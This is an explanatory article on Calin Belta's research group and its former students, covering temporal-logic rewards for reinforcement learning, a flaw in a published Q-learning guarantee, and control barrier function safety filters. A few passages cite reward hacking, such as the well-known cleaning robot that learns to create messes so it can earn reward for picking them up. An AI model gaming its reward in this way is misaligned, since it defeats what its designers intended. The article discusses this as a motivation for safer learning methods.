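# Calin Belta's students and the spread of safe learning from formal specifications

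## Belta's research group and the ideas its members share

Calin Belta is a Romanian-American control engineer who works on making robots and other machines provably meet formal specifications. A formal specification is a requirement written in a language precise enough for a computer to check whether a given behaviour meets it. Belta took his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2003, taught at Drexel University until 2005, and then spent almost two decades at Boston University, where he founded the robotics laboratory. Since 2024 he has held an endowed chair at the University of Maryland. His group there, the EXACT lab (for "Explainable and Assured Control for Autonomy"), aims to make control and machine learning systems safe, explainable and interpretable.

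Two of the group's methods apply to machines that learn. One turns a written requirement into a numerical score for a learning algorithm to increase. The other uses control barrier functions to check the commands a learning system sends to the motors and change any that would lead out of a safe region. Belta developed both with students and postdocs, several of whom now run their own laboratories.

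### Rich requirements for complex machines

For a decade or more, Belta has described the gap his group works in with much the same contrast between control theory and formal methods, including in *Formal Methods for Dynamical Systems*, a talk from his years as an associate professor in Boston. Control theory checks complex models of physical processes, usually differential equations, against simple requirements, such as settling at a fixed point or never leaving a given region. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs and circuits correct, checks simple models, usually finite graphs of states and transitions, against rich requirements. A robot that must fetch and deliver a part while keeping clear of people needs both the differential equations and the rich requirement.

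Temporal logic is the usual language for rich requirements. Its formulas start from statements that are true or false at a given moment ("the robot is in region A"), join them with "and", "or" and "not", and add operators for time. "Always φ" holds if φ is true at every moment, and "eventually φ" if φ is true at some moment. "φ until ψ" holds if ψ is true at some moment and φ is true at every moment before that. Operators can be nested, and their order matters. "Always eventually φ" describes a patrol, since φ must keep coming true, while "eventually always φ" describes parking, since φ must stay true from some moment on.

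Kloetzer and Belta (2006), in *A Fully Automated Framework for Control of Linear Systems from LTL Specifications*, joined the two fields for linear systems of the form dx/dt = Ax + b + Bu, where x is the state and u is the control input, which must stay within fixed bounds. Marius Kloetzer was Belta's doctoral student at the time. The requirement is a temporal-logic formula whose basic statements are linear inequalities in x. Kloetzer and Belta look for starting states and a control rule such that every resulting trajectory satisfies the formula and stays inside a given bounded region.

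Their method has three steps.

1. Each inequality cuts the space of states along a flat surface, so that n inequalities leave at most 2ⁿ flat-sided pieces. Inside any one piece, every basic fact keeps the same truth value. Kloetzer and Belta make each piece a node in a graph. They draw an arrow from a piece to its neighbour if some controller drives every state in the piece out through the shared face in finite time, and an arrow from a piece to itself if some controller can hold the system there for ever.
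2. The graph is finite, so ordinary model checking (the search procedure that computer scientists use to test a finite system against a formula) can find paths through it that satisfy the formula.
3. Every arrow on the path already has a controller attached. The machine runs the controller for its current piece and switches when it crosses into the next.

Linearity makes the first step computable. Kloetzer and Belta need to check only the corners of a piece. If each corner has a permitted input that makes the velocity point the right way, interpolating between those inputs gives a controller for the whole piece. They implemented the procedure in a Matlab package, LTLCON, which turns a formula into a controller without human help.

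The guarantee covers all trajectories from the chosen starting states, but the designer must know A, b and B, and even ten inequalities can produce 1,024 pieces. The method can also fail to find a solution where one exists, because an arrow requires a controller that works for every state in a piece.

In May 2025 the 2006 paper won the Test of Time Award from HSCC, the conference on hybrid systems (systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching) where it appeared. According to HSCC's *Call for Nominations*, a small committee of specialists chooses the winner from older conference papers that opened new research directions or brought new applications into the field. The award is good evidence that the paper mattered to Belta's own research community, which studies hybrid systems, but not much evidence either way about whether it mattered to machine learning.

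The group began using learning because A and B are unknown for many robots. Belta gave dexterous manipulation as an example in the abstract of a November 2025 talk, in the University of Florida's *Seminar* (2025). A robotic hand that handles objects has many dimensions and only partly known dynamics, and he argued that planning and control for such machines require machine learning.

### Five careers

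The *People* page of Calin Belta's lab lists 41 former doctoral students and postdocs, ten of them as professors. The page is partly out of date, since it still lists Wei Xiao and Max Cohen as postdocs. Xiao has since joined Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) and Cohen, after two years at Caltech, is an assistant professor at NC State, which brings the number of professors to twelve. Fifteen others went to companies, including Amazon, MathWorks, Microsoft Research and the self-driving firm Motional. Seven have no destination listed, and the remaining seven held research posts at universities and institutes.

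More of the group went into industry than into faculty posts, and ideas are harder to trace in industry because companies publish less of their work. The following sections cover five people who all became professors, so they are a good sample of how the ideas spread through universities but not of how they spread elsewhere.

Four of them worked on learning from temporal logic. Zhaodan Kong was a postdoc in Boston from November 2012 to December 2014 and moved straight to the University of California, Davis, where he has been an associate professor since July 2020, according to UC Davis' *Zhaodan Kong, Ph.D*. Derya Aksaray was a postdoc from 2014 to 2016, went on to MIT and the University of Minnesota, and joined Northeastern University in August 2022. The group's list gives her title as associate professor, but her own page, *Derya Aksaray*, and Northeastern University's *Faculty Spotlight*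 give it as assistant professor. Kong, Aksaray, Belta and two others wrote one of the early papers on the subject, *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016).

Cristian-Ioan Vasile did his doctorate in the group from 2012 to 2016 and is now an assistant professor of mechanical engineering at Lehigh. His current project develops ways to assess what learning-enabled robots can do before a planner assigns them tasks (Lehigh University, *Cristian-Ioan Vasile and David Saldaña*). Xiao Li started in September 2015 and finished in December 2019. After a postdoc at MIT, he became an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in December 2022 (Shanghai Jiao Tong University staff page, *李潇*). Li, Vasile and Belta wrote *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) together.

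Wei Xiao worked on barrier functions. He was a doctoral student from 2018 to 2021 under Belta and the Boston control theorist Christos Cassandras. According to his own page, *Wei Xiao*, he was a postdoc at MIT with the roboticist Daniela Rus from 2021 to 2025 and started at WPI in August 2025.

Everyone here except Kong spent time at MIT before taking a faculty job, and Li and Xiao both published with Rus there. Some of the ideas that spread from Boston to several universities therefore went through Rus's laboratory first.

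### Scoring a trajectory

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state, with probabilities that are not given in advance. A reward function assigns numbers to what happens. The algorithm adjusts the policy, which is the rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected total reward.

The designer specifies only the reward, and a poorly chosen reward can teach the wrong behavior. Li and colleagues repeat the well-known example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for each mess it picks up and may learn to make messes first. A temporal-logic formula usually specifies the task more precisely than a hand-made reward, but by itself it only returns yes or no, so a robot that has never succeeded learns nothing from repeated failures.

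The robustness degree replaces the yes or no with a number. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if the trajectory violates it, and its size gives the margin. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

- For an inequality f(s) < c, the robustness at a given moment is c − f(s).
- "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger.
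- "Always" takes the smallest value over time and "eventually" the largest.
- "φ until ψ" combines these. For each moment, take the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value up to then; the answer is the largest number this gives.

Li and colleagues illustrate the rules with a system that passes through two states, 11 and then 5, and the formula "eventually s is below 10". The margins are 10 − 11 = −1 and 10 − 5 = 5, so the robustness is max(−1, 5) = 5 and the trajectory satisfies the formula. For "always s is below 10", the robustness would be min(−1, 5) = −1, so the trajectory would violate the formula. In each case a single state determines the robustness, so "eventually" would still return 5 if the first state were 1,000 instead of 11.

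Aksaray and colleagues use signal temporal logic, in which every temporal operator has a time interval. One of their examples is "visit regions A and B every 3 minutes" during a ten-minute mission, where A is the stretch from 5 to 6 on a line and B is the stretch from 1 to 2. One signal that keeps to the schedule has a robustness of 0.35, so it still satisfies the formula after any disturbance that shifts it by less than 0.35. The highest possible robustness is 0.5, because no point in a region of width 1 is more than 0.5 from both edges. A second signal, which misses B in the first three minutes, has a robustness of −1.

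Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas defined this measure, robustness, in a 2006 paper, *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, which won Runtime Verification's 2025 *Test of Time Award*. Belta's group added the use of robustness as a reward for learning, first with signal temporal logic and then with a logic that Li, Vasile and Belta designed for robot tasks. Because expected robustness is an average, a policy can score well and still violate the formula on some runs. It may also violate the formula many times during training.

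### Staying inside a safe set

Barrier functions give a firmer assurance for a narrower kind of requirement, namely "always stay in the safe set". The designer describes the set with a function b(x) that is zero or positive at safe states and negative elsewhere. Control theorists call the set forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Xiao and Belta, in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019), took over from earlier work a condition on the input that secures this:

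db/dt + α(b(x)) ≥ 0

Here db/dt is the rate at which b changes as the system moves, which depends on the input u. The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, α(b) is large, so b can decrease quickly. The allowed rate of decrease shrinks closer to the edge and reaches zero on it, so the system cannot leave the safe set.

Suppose a robot drives along a line towards a wall at the 10-metre mark, where x is its position in metres and the input u is its speed in metres per second. Take b = 10 − x, so that db/dt = −u, and let α(b) be 0.5b. The condition becomes u ≤ 0.5(10 − x). The robot's speed limit is therefore 3 metres per second at x = 4 and 0.5 at x = 9, and the robot must stop at the wall.

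A safety filter applies this condition to commands from a separate main controller. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the filter chooses, from all permitted inputs that meet the barrier condition, the one with the smallest squared distance from the main controller's command. If that command is 2 metres per second, the filter passes it unchanged at 4 metres and cuts it to 0.5 metres per second at 9 metres. The method appeals to people who work on reinforcement learning because the main controller can be anything, including a neural network halfway through its training.

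The filter needs a model of how the input affects the system, which reinforcement learning is meant to do without. It also doesn't guarantee that the system will complete its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filtered system can remain safe but settle at an unwanted point or circle forever.

Real vehicles raise two further difficulties. First, if the robot's input is its acceleration rather than its speed, u drops out of db/dt, and the condition no longer constrains it. In that case u appears only in the second derivative of b, and Xiao and Belta's main contribution was a version of the method for such cases. Second, brakes have limits, so a car that approaches an obstacle too fast may have no available input that meets the condition. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Max Cohen (who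 is on Belta's alumni list) and colleagues (2026) work out, for linear systems, the region of states in which the filter still has a solution.

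## Computing rewards from temporal-logic formulas

A robustness degree scores a whole trajectory, but most reinforcement-learning algorithms need a reward after every action. Aksaray and colleagues found a way to derive these rewards from the robustness degree for Q-learning, one of the simplest of these algorithms, and both Belta's group and outside researchers have built on their method. It worked well in simulation, but the performance guarantee published with it is wrong.

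### Fitting a formula to Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move, the algorithm replaces the entry with a weighted average of its old value and a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the highest entry for the next state. The weight on the new estimate is the step size. The finished policy takes the action with the highest entry in each state.

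STL formulas don't fit this scheme, partly because the right action can depend on the past. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) gives the example of a system on a line that must keep visiting two stretches, from −2.5 to 0 and from 0 to 2.5, with no more than three steps between visits. If the system is now at 1.5 and its last three positions were −0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, it must head for the negative stretch immediately. If they were −1.5, −2.5 and −0.5, it has just been there and can wait. A table indexed by current position has the same row for both cases.

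The robustness score also has the wrong form for Q-learning, which maximises a sum of rewards. The robustness of "eventually φ" is a maximum over time and that of "always φ" is a minimum, and neither is available until the trajectory ends.

Aksaray and colleagues considered only formulas of the form "always φ" or "eventually φ" and enlarged the state to hold the last τ positions, where τ is just large enough to check φ once. If φ has no temporal operators of its own, τ is 1 and the state stays the same.

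They dealt with the maximum by using the log-sum-exp approximation:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

The right-hand side is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most (log n)/β, so a large β makes it accurate. With eight time steps and β = 50, the error is at most 0.042. Aksaray and colleagues then dropped the logarithm and the factor 1/β, arguing that an increasing function doesn't change which policy is best. That leaves a sum, so each time step can have its own reward. For "eventually φ" the reward is e^(βr), where r is the robustness of φ over the last τ positions, and for "always φ" it is −e^(−βr). To train on the probability of satisfaction instead, they replaced r with 1 if the last τ positions satisfy φ and 0 if they don't.

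### Partial credit

In their main test, a simulated robot on a 4-by-4 grid had to patrol two diagonally adjacent cells, A and B, visiting each at least once in every window of three time steps throughout a 14-step mission. Here τ is 3, and the grid has 676 possible three-step paths. The robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.93 and otherwise slipped in a nearby direction.

Aksaray and colleagues trained one policy on robustness and another on the probability of satisfaction, for 2,000 episodes each, then ran each 500 times. The policy trained on robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of runs, and the other did so in 73.2%.

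Their explanation is that robustness gives "partial credit". A path that almost keeps to the patrol earns more than one that strays far from it, so the algorithm can improve gradually. The satisfaction reward is the same for both paths, so the search is close to random until the robot happens to succeed. The averages they report fit this account. Every successful run on this grid has a robustness of exactly 0.5, because positions are cell centres. The mean scores of 0.422 and 0.084 therefore imply that failed runs averaged about −0.7 under robustness training and about −1.1 under satisfaction training.

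Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) found an even larger gap in an earlier version of the work, *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*. After 1,200 training episodes on a similar patrol, their robustness policy satisfied the formula in every test run and their satisfaction policy in none. They point out that with unlimited training the satisfaction policy should do at least as well, so the advantage is in learning speed. Both papers tested only one trained policy per method, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. On easier tasks, where the robot only had to reach a region, both rewards led to success almost every time.

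### An error in the guarantee

Aksaray and colleagues also state a theorem that the policy with the highest approximate score satisfies the formula with a probability at most (1/β) log(T − τ + 2) below the best possible, where T is the length of the mission. For "reach the goal within 7 steps" and β = 50, the shortfall should be no more than 0.042.

The proof relies on dropping the logarithm. This is harmless if each policy always produces the same trajectory. In a random system, however, the algorithm maximises an average, and the average of a logarithm can rank two policies differently from the average of the quantity inside it. Suppose the robot has a choice between two actions:

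| Action | What happens | Chance of success | Average score with the logarithm | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Holds the goal for seven steps with probability 0.5, otherwise never reaches it | 0.5 | about 0.54 | about 3.5e^50 |
| b | Visits the goal for one step, with certainty | 1 | about 1.00 | about e^50 |

Without the logarithm, a scores 3.5 times as high as b. Q-learning would therefore learn a policy that succeeds with probability 0.5, although the theorem guarantees at least 0.958. Increasing β doesn't help, because 3.5e^β is greater than e^β for every β.

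"Always" formulas have a similar problem. When the reward depends only on satisfaction, a good step subtracts almost nothing and a bad step subtracts 1, so the sum counts bad steps. A policy that breaks the rule for one step in every run then scores better than one that follows the rule throughout 80% of runs and breaks it for ten steps in each of the others.

Training on robustness also affects how much risk the learned policy takes. According to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022), maximising the expected exponential of a reward is risk-seeking if the exponent is positive and risk-averse if it is negative. By the same logic, the rewards for "eventually" favour gambling on a very good outcome, while those for "always" favour caution. The patrol is an "always" task, so some of the 93.6% may be due to this caution rather than to partial credit.

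The step sizes are a separate problem. Q-learning converges to the best policy if its step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. Aksaray and colleagues state this condition but use a step size of 0.95^k in episode k, which sums to only 19. By episode 200 a new observation has a weight of 0.0035%, so the remaining 1,800 episodes could hardly correct early estimates. The measured success rates are still valid, but the convergence theorem doesn't apply to the policies that achieved them.

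Later papers mostly repeated the argument. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) uses the same step sizes and also drops the logarithm. Ikemoto and Ushio, at Osaka University, drop the logarithm too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) use the same approximation in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* to make policies tolerate delays. They state that their approximate solution converges to the true one as β goes to infinity, which looks open to the same counterexample. They keep the step size at or above 0.0001, so the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares now do too. No later paper appears to correct the 2016 theorem by name.

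The 2015 method avoids the approximation but has a different flaw. Jones and colleagues waited until the end of each episode and then worked backwards, setting the value of each state to the larger of its own robustness and the expected value of what follows. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) explains that recursions of this kind fail in random systems because the expected value of a maximum can be larger than the maximum of the expected values. Suppose the robustness is 0.2 now, −1 at the next step, and then either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The maximum is then either 1 or 0.2 with equal probability, so its expected value is 0.6. The recursion averages the last step to 0 before comparing it with the earlier values, so it returns 0.2. The recursion is exact for the probability of satisfaction, where the only scores are 0 and 1, so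 the flaw affects only the robustness version, which did better in the experiments.

A known remedy is to add the best score so far to the state. *To the Max* (2024) does this with an extra variable to build a general method for maximising the highest reward, which works whether the system is random or predictable.

### A shorter memory

With m possible positions, storing the last τ of them can produce up to m^τ histories, so the table soon becomes unmanageable as the time window grows. After moving to Minnesota, Aksaray worked on this problem with Harish Venkataraman and Peter Seiler.

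Venkataraman and colleagues replaced the history with one flag for each part of the formula. For "visit A within h steps", the flag is set to 1 when the robot visits A and then counts down to zero. The requirement holds as long as the flag is above zero, so the robot's state needs to include only its position and its flags. In a patrol task on 36 cells, flags cut the time for 10,000 training episodes from 21 minutes to 6 when τ was 3, and from 290 minutes to 18 when τ was 5. When τ was 6, the table of histories exceeded Matlab's size limit, while the version with flags took 24 minutes.

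The saving rules out rewards based on robustness, because a flag records when the robot last visited A but not how close it has come since. The method can therefore reward only satisfaction and gives no partial credit. The trained policies satisfied the patrol formula in 68% to 84% of runs, depending on the length of the window. Venkataraman and colleagues left robustness for future work.

### A logic for robot tasks

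Li and colleagues used a different method that needs neither the longer state nor the sum of rewards. They started from the problem of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer didn't intend. They took the term and the cleaning-robot example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues.

Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta found signal temporal logic (STL) awkward for describing robot tasks because every temporal operator needs a time limit. Someone who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge would have to say how long the robot may take to open the door, and a limit that its motors can't meet would make the task impossible. Their alternative, truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), makes time limits optional and applies to finite trajectories of any length. It also has a "then" operator for tasks that must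 happen in order.

They trained the policy with relative entropy policy search. The robot carries out a batch of trajectories, and the algorithm scores each one as a whole. It gives the better ones exponentially more weight and refits the policy to the weighted batch, limiting how far the policy can move in each update. Because the algorithm uses only one score per trajectory, given at the end, the robustness degree can serve as the reward without approximation.

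Li and colleagues first tried this on a simulated arm with three joints. One task was to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. The other was to visit three goals in order, without returning to any of them, while avoiding three obstacles. They compared the TLTL reward with two hand-made ones. One gave fixed scores for goals and collisions, and the other was a weighted sum of distances whose weights they chose by a systematic search. They trained each version from four random starting points.

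On the simpler task, the well-tuned distance reward did about as well as TLTL. On the ordered task, TLTL was clearly better, and the fixed points led to no useful policy. Li and colleagues measured every policy by its TLTL robustness, which only the TLTL method had trained on. They chose it because a positive value guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the task, whereas the hand-made scores give no such guarantee. That is a reasonable argument for checking whether robustness is positive, but a less convincing one for comparing averages. They don't report how often the simulated arm succeeded.

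The experiment on a real robot is better evidence because it counted successes. A Baxter, a two-armed research robot, had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required it to avoid hitting the table or the toaster, reach the slot, keep its gripper closed until then, and keep it open afterwards. Training took 80 rounds of ten attempts at about six seconds each, or roughly 80 minutes of movement. The TLTL policy then succeeded in all ten test trials, which is still compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. A policy trained on a hand-tuned reward never learned when to open the gripper.

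Li and colleagues removed the toaster during training, so that the arm could pass through the space where it would stand and receive a penalty without causing damage. Li later combined temporal-logic rewards with barrier functions to prevent collisions during training as well.

### Crediting more than the worst sub-task

When a formula joins several requirements with "and", its robustness is the lowest of their scores. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the robot always works on the requirement with the lowest score. But which score is lowest depends on the units. Baxter's gripper position runs from 0 to 100, while its distances to the toaster are fractions of a metre, so a gripper error of 40 would hide any error in position. Li and colleagues had to rescale the scores by hand, which brings back some of the tuning that the formula was supposed to replace.

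*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017), also from Belta's group, approximates the minimum with a smooth log-sum-exp function and, unlike the Q-learning method, keeps the logarithm. With this approximation, all the requirements affect the score. A smaller β spreads their influence more evenly but makes the approximation less accurate.

Averages are another option. Under the usual definition, a robot that breaks an "always" rule once scores the same as one that breaks it equally badly at every step. A plain average would distinguish them, but it would also give a positive score to a trajectory with margins of 0.9 and −0.1, which violates the formula. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta avoid this in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) by using a geometric mean when every requirement holds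 and averaging only the violations when one fails, so the sign still shows whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. They extended the idea to continuous time in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) and published a more general version in 2024.

They designed these scores for controllers that plan with a known model. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) compares how well different robustness measures help an algorithm learn. It treats robustness as a form of reward shaping, meaning extra reward that guides a learner towards its goal.

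### Learning the formula from data

All of these methods start from a formula that someone has already written. Kong instead worked on finding a formula that describes a set of recorded behaviours. As a postdoc in Boston, he published *Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Prediction from Data* (2014) with Belta, Jones and two others. He followed it with a paper on detecting anomalous behaviour in 2016, after moving to Davis.

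Robustness is useful here for much the same reason as in reinforcement learning. Suppose an engineer has temperature records from healthy and faulty engines and wants a rule of the form "always, the temperature is below c". A yes-or-no check gives only the number of engines that a given c misclassifies. The robustness degree also gives the margin for each engine, which an optimisation algorithm can use to choose whether to raise or lower c. An engineer can read the resulting rule, and in principle the same formula could then serve as a reward.

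### From robustness back to probability

In the more recent *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2026), Bozkurt, Belta and Lin replace the sharp switch from false to true in each inequality with a probability that rises gradually with the margin. The reward then changes smoothly as the robot moves, so a simulator that can calculate how a small change in an action alters the motion can also calculate how it alters the reward.

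*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) applies the same smoothing to STL. It doesn't maximise expected robustness, because a policy can have a high average and still fail often. For example, a policy that scores 1 in half its runs and −0.1 in the rest violates the formula half the time, but its average of 0.45 is higher than that of a policy that scores 0.3 every time.

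The method translates the formula into a small machine with clocks that runs alongside the robot. For example, a rule might require a robot that leaves a target region to return within one time unit. When the robot leaves, the machine starts a clock. If the robot returns in time, that obligation moves to an accepting state. Otherwise, it moves permanently to a rejecting state. At each step, the robot earns reward according to how much of the probability is in accepting states. Any policy that earns the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. A policy can also satisfy the formula with probability 1 and earn less, so a lower total gives only a lower bound on the chance of success.

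Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, including robot arms and a robotic hand. The comparison methods used robustness as their reward and had access to either the last 5, 50 or 500 observations or a neural network with its own memory. They were sometimes competitive when the task was only to visit two regions in order and stay within limits. When the formula also required the robot to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, their performance dropped sharply, while the reward machine still reached satisfaction rates at or near the maximum. The reward machine's memory held at most 50 entries in these tests, and once it is full, the machine counts any new obligation as a failure.

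## Keeping a learning robot safe with barrier functions

Temporal-logic rewards discourage collisions but don't prevent them. Belta's group therefore added barrier functions in 2019, and Wei Xiao later built them into neural networks at MIT. The safety proofs apply only while some available command satisfies the barrier condition, and the published methods mostly leave the designer to ensure this.

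### Two arms and a hot dog

In *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (2019), Li, Serlin and colleagues trained two robot arms to cook and serve hot dogs. One arm, a Jaco, had to switch on a grill, cook a sausage, put it in a bun and add ketchup. The other, a Baxter, had to serve the hot dog once it was ready and a customer was there.

They wrote both tasks in TLTL and added a knowledge base of facts that always hold, such as "the gripper cannot be open and closed at once". Software then turned the combined formula into an automaton, a graph whose nodes represent stages of the task. The automaton moves along an arrow from one node to another when that arrow's condition becomes true. Some arrows lead to trap states, from which the robot can no longer complete the task.

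Their small example is a robot that must visit A or B, then C, and always avoid D. At each step, the reward is the robustness of whichever useful arrow is closest to being true, so at first the reward rises as the robot approaches the nearer of A and B. Entering C too early, or D at any time, would lead to the trap state, so barrier functions block both regions. Once the robot reaches A, the reward guides it to C and the barrier blocks only D. The robot gets a reward at every step without the approximation that Aksaray and colleagues needed.

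The barrier condition lets the robot's margin from a forbidden region shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. A safety filter applies this rule to the learned actions, but in practice only for the nearest forbidden region. Li and colleagues note that applying it to all forbidden regions at once would give broader protection but might restrict the robot too much.

They trained the policies in simulation, for six hours on cooking and three on serving, and compared four set-ups: the automaton reward alone, with barriers, with the knowledge base, and with both. They also steered each simulated robot by remote control to record 200 demonstrations, which they used to train two imitation-learning methods. They then tested each finished policy in 30 trials, with the plates and ketchup in random positions.

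Barriers noticeably raised the success rate on both tasks. Li and colleagues explain that the policy no longer had to learn to avoid collisions and got more practice per episode, since a violation without barriers ended the episode. The knowledge base helped mainly with serving, whose automaton has more branches. Neither imitation method learned to cook, although both ran on default settings and might have done better with more demonstrations.

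The barrier values stayed above zero throughout training, so the robots never left the safe region. Without barriers, a penalty made violations less severe over time but didn't eliminate them. The lack of violations with barriers is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the training environment moved the gripper according to the same simple linear model that the barrier calculation assumed. On the real arms, safety also depends on how closely each arm follows the planned path.

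Li and colleagues say their work is limited by the linear model and by planning the gripper's path without considering the arm's joints. They also didn't verify the learned policy, so there is no proof that the robot will finish the hot dog.

The paper connects this work to value alignment, the problem of giving learning systems objectives that match what people intend. It argues that people can read a formula and see what it rewards, which makes reward hacking less likely. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether people make fewer mistakes with formulas than with other rewards. A readable formula can also be incomplete. If nobody writes down that the gripper mustn't crush the sausage, the formula won't reward the robot for handling it gently.

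### Barriers for acceleration

The hot dog planner set the gripper's velocity, so each command changed the margin directly. Xiao and Belta introduced the high-order control barrier function (HOCBF) for inputs that change the margin only indirectly, such as a car's acceleration, in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*. They published a journal version in 2021.

Suppose a car with speed v follows another that keeps a constant speed v₀. Let b be the gap between them minus the smallest safe gap, and let u be the rear car's acceleration. Then db/dt = v₀ − v, which doesn't contain u. Xiao and Belta therefore define a second function:

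ψ = db/dt + k₁b

If ψ never becomes negative, b meets the ordinary barrier condition and never becomes negative either. It is enough, then, to protect ψ, and its derivative does contain u: dψ/dt = −u + k₁(v₀ − v). Applying the barrier condition again, as dψ/dt + k₂ψ ≥ 0, gives a limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ (k₁ + k₂)(v₀ − v) + k₁k₂b

The designer chooses the positive constants k₁ and k₂. If the input appeared only in the third derivative of b, the designer would have to repeat the same step once more. The guarantee also requires b and ψ to be non-negative at the start, so the car can't initially be closing the gap faster than k₁b.

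Quan Nguyen and Koushil Sreenath had published this linear version in 2016 as the exponential control barrier function. Xiao and Belta's generalisation replaces multiplication by k₁ and k₂ with any suitable increasing functions, and the choice affects how the car drives. After 20 seconds of their cruise-control simulation, the car had half a millimetre of spare gap left with the linear version and 13 metres with quadratic functions and smaller constants.

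They also let b change over time, so that a barrier can enforce a deadline in signal temporal logic. For example, suppose a robot 21 metres from a charger must get within 1 metre of it in 10 seconds. The designer can draw a 21-metre-radius circle around the charger and shrink the radius by 2 metres per second. A robot that stays inside the circle will meet the deadline. Xiao and Belta credit this use of barriers to Lars Lindemann and Dimos Dimarogonas.

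### When no command satisfies the condition

With v₀ = 15 m/s, v = 20 m/s, b = 10 m and k₁ = k₂ = 0.5, the starting condition just holds, since ψ = −5 + 5 = 0. The command u can be at most −5 + 2.5 = −2.5, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the car can brake at no more than 2 m/s², the filter has no available command that satisfies the condition.

Yet the car isn't in danger. Braking at 2 m/s² would slow it to the other car's speed within 6.25 of its 10 spare metres. The HOCBF condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and here it is too strict. With k₁ = k₂ = 1, the limit is zero, so the car needn't brake yet. If it then follows the limit exactly, its braking peaks at 1.84 m/s², which the brakes can deliver.

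Xiao and Belta suggest the opposite adjustment, multiplying the functions by small penalties so that the car brakes earlier and more gently. This worked in their simulation, where the car began with 90 metres to spare. In the example above, any k₁ below 0.5 would make ψ negative at the start, so the guarantee would not apply. Xiao and Belta say that the starting condition must still hold, but they leave the cases where it can't to future methods.

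Xiao, Cassandras and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with Multiple Control Inputs* that input limits can easily leave the filter without a solution. One cause is a condition that omits some of the controls. For a wheeled robot approaching an obstacle, the driving force appears in the second derivative of b and the turning command in the third. If the designer stops at the second derivative, the filter can brake the robot but not steer it. The paper's method includes both controls, so the robot has more ways to satisfy the condition.

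Xiao and Belta's functions are defined only for nonnegative values, so the condition has no meaning once a disturbance pushes the system out of the safe set. Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas (*High-order Barrier Functions*, 2021) use functions that are also defined for negative values. They prove that the system then returns towards the safe set, provided that the set is closed and bounded. Their version also covers systems whose relative degree varies from place to place.

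*Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the HOCBF condition can fail even when the input has no limits. Max Cohen had left Belta's group by then. The paper's example is equivalent to a cart that must stay within 1 metre of the centre of a track, with b = 1 − x². At the centre, acceleration has no effect on the second derivative of b. If both constants are 1, the condition there reduces to 2v² ≤ 1, so no command can satisfy it above 0.71 m/s, even though the cart still has a metre to stop. Just beside the centre, the filter requires very large forces.

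Their repair subtracts a correction from b only when ψ is negative, meaning that the cart is approaching an edge too fast for its position. At the centre, the correction is zero and the problem disappears. The result is an ordinary control barrier function, so existing theorems about stability and robustness apply. The repair alone wouldn't help the car with weak brakes, because the proof assumes unlimited inputs.

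### Learning the constants

Xiao, Belta and others had also tried adaptive control barrier functions, in which the penalties change as the system moves. With the right rules for changing them, the condition becomes necessary as well as sufficient, but finding those rules is difficult. *BarrierNet* (2021), by Xiao, Hasani, Xiao Li and Daniela Rus, instead trains a neural network to choose the penalties. A journal version appeared in 2023.

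BarrierNet produces a command in three steps:

1. The network receives observations, such as the positions and speeds of the robot and nearby vehicles.
2. It outputs a proposed command and a positive penalty for each stage of the barrier condition.
3. The final layer finds the command closest to the proposal that satisfies the condition with those penalties.

During training, the algorithm compares the final command with an expert controller's. It can calculate how a small change in the proposal or the penalties would alter the final command, so it adjusts both. An ordinary safety filter has fixed constants, so it may keep the robot further from obstacles than necessary.

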